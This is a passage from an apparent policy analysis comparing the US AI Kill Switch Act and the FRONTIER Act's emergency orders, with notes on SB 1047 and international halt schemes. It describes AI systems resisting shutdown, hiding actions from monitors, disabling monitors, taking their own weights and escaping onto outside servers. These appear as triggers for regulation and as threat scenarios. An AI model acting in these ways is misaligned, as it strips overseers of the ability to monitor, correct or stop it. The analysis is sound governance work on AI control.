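The bill covers only AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies only if a company operates the system or a product containing it, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

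A cloud company such as Amazon could meet this test for a model it sells through its own service, which would usefully cover servers the developer doesn't control. The firm in the Brown example probably wouldn't meet it, since a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from one agent. The licensing developer probably would, but it can't stop the firm's replicas. The building's owner isn't covered either. This arrangement is hypothetical but fairly ordinary, and no company in it would clearly be obliged to have a working switch.

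The revenue test may also exempt the newest models. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading its developer wouldn't be covered for it until 2027 at the earliest. The Secretary has to update the definitions every year and could correct this.

An order is possible only after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
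- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include disabling a monitor or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

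Apart from the criterion about deaths and damage, these are easy to meet. An agent that hid a single action from a monitor could meet the definition, although the order would have to be proportionate. But the Secretary can use this power only after something has happened. If testers found that a model could help someone build a weapon, the Secretary couldn't order it stopped before anyone tried.

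The definition also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test and used an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were attacking another company. It would be better to settle this question in the bill's text than during an emergency.

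A company has up to 15 days to report an incident. If the Secretary learned of the danger only from a report filed on the last day, the legal delay would be about 300 times as long as the 71-minute stop in the earlier example of hourly permissions.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

On the same day as the Kill Switch Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill on overseeing leading AI developers. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model before it does any damage. The order could cover training and a company's internal use as well as public deployment.

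The evidence has to concern an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" means the risk is present or impending.

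The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, even without a technical assessment. The Secretary normally warns the developer first and gives it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if there is no time. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

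The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan adds that every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. This would be a considerable improvement, since Anthropic said it received no specific details of the government's concern in June. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, a fifth of the time that the Kill Switch Act gives companies to report an incident.

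| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | When a catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| What the order can stop | Inference, access or the whole system | Training, deployment or internal use |
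| How long it lasts | No set limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Duty to build the capability beforehand | Yes | None stated |
| Government check that the model has stopped | Yes | None stated |
| Largest civil penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violation a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison may influence an executive more than a daily fine, which the company pays.

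An order under section 8 would handle the Brown example better. By default it covers modified versions of the named model, and later models trained largely on that model's outputs or weights. It also binds others who take part in the suspended deployment, which could include the firm and perhaps the operator of its data centre. But if nobody had prepared a way to stop those replicas, the company receiving the order would still have to work out how to comply.

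The bill would require developers to report stolen weights, a loss of control and some kinds of deception by a model, but the Secretary couldn't suspend the model unless the incident also pointed to an imminent catastrophe. If an agent escaped onto a few outside servers with no sign of large-scale harm, the developer might therefore have to report it while the Secretary had no power to suspend the model.

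The two bills could also conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to Section 8. The Kill Switch Act does not, so if Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that an order under that act was unenforceable. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence to the Kill Switch Act that expressly refers to Section 8.

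### When a court could intervene

Neither bill lets a company keep running its model simply by appealing. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force suits a shutdown, since a dangerous model could do a lot of damage during an appeal.

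The FRONTIER Act would limit the courts further. A developer could request a hearing before an officer designated by the Secretary, who would have to justify the order there. But except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, it would never have to be defended in an ordinary lawsuit. The June block lasted less than three weeks, so a similar block under this bill could end before a judge examined the evidence. The Secretary would need materially different facts to issue a new order.

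Halting all of Anthropic's models for 45 days would also put about $5.7 billion of revenue at risk, based on its average second-quarter sales of $126 million a day. That is more than five times the amount of property damage that the bill uses to define a catastrophe. An order covering one model would cost far less, and lives may be at stake, but these figures are a reason to review a broad order within days. The bill requires the Secretary to lift any part of an order that is no longer needed. A developer can apply for this, and the Secretary has 14 days to decide.

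### Where the bills stand, and what California tried

By the end of November 2026, neither bill had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan. Both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. He will be better placed to promote a new version afterwards, because House Democrats, who will control the House from January, have elected him chair of their caucus.

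The sponsors are still changing the FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws. The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An outline that Trahan published on 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect people more and override weaker ones, but no bill text has followed. Even under the July text, a state could arguably still require shutdown capability, because the text doesn't list it among the restricted areas.

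California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have required developers of very expensive models to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training began. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Companies that run large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

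Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill was still a better specification than the Kill Switch Act on the two points that matter most here, because it defined the shutdown and gave duties to the owner of the machines. It would not have covered licensed or stolen copies outside the developer's control, except where a cluster operator could stop them.

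### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act want the power to shut down AI systems in place before anyone needs it. One supporter, quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Another argues that developers who can stop their agents will be able to release them faster and sell them for higher-stakes work.

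Lisa Klaassen and Frazier think lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They are right that what it would shut off is unclear, because the Kill Switch Act doesn't define its central term.

Under both bills, a politically appointed cabinet secretary decides whether to order a stop. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consult other officials, which may slow a careless order, but they all work for the same president. A better check might be a technical body that has to publish its assessment within a few days of the order.

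It is harder to settle what evidence should justify a stop, because each bill protects against a different mistake. The Kill Switch Act would let officials respond to small warning signs, but only after an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could act in advance, but only against very large harms. A model that has begun to tamper with its monitors might therefore justify an order under the first bill but not the second, while one that testers consider capable of a catastrophic attack might justify an order only under the second. Congress could combine the two approaches by allowing a short stop on modest evidence and requiring a fuller finding for a longer one.

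Much of this disagreement is about the power to order a stop, so it is a weaker objection to requiring companies to build and test the means of stopping. Congress could impose that requirement without giving any official a new power. A developer that had shut down its whole deployment in a drill would be better prepared for its own emergencies and the government's. But the ability to stop a deployment doesn't help if the company is unwilling to use it, and Colgan and colleagues list an unwilling developer among the cases where they expect the earlier rungs to fail.

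Colgan and colleagues instead criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should order a shutdown and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. A more complete law would identify an owner for every replica, require that owner to be able to stop it within a fixed time, and specify who may enter the building if the owner doesn't answer.

### A halt in several countries

An American order binds companies under the jurisdiction of American courts. It could make a US developer send stop commands to its replicas abroad, but it couldn't make a foreign utility open a breaker. The Kill Switch Act allows investigations outside the United States only where other applicable law permits them.

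Some researchers therefore want governments to prepare a joint halt. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett and colleagues (2025) argue for building the capability in advance, so that countries could use it if they later agreed a halt was necessary. They discuss tracking AI chips, controlling their manufacture and monitoring what people use them for, among other measures. These measures are much larger undertakings than a shutdown button at one company, and they depend on governments knowing where most of the chips are and being able to check each other's claims.

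The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the same assumptions. It would bring clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the hardware was off. A server with eight H100s would fall below the threshold but can be enough to run a copy of a fairly large model. The treaty is therefore better suited to preventing new training than to finding the last copy of an existing model.

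Governments would take far too long to negotiate a halt after an emergency had begun. They could make a narrower agreement beforehand, in which each names an office that is staffed at all hours, accepts signed requests identifying a set of weights, and has the legal power to stop any copies of that model running in its country. Governments would probably reserve the right to refuse a request, particularly one from a rival, but a developer would still know whom to call about a site that had stopped responding.
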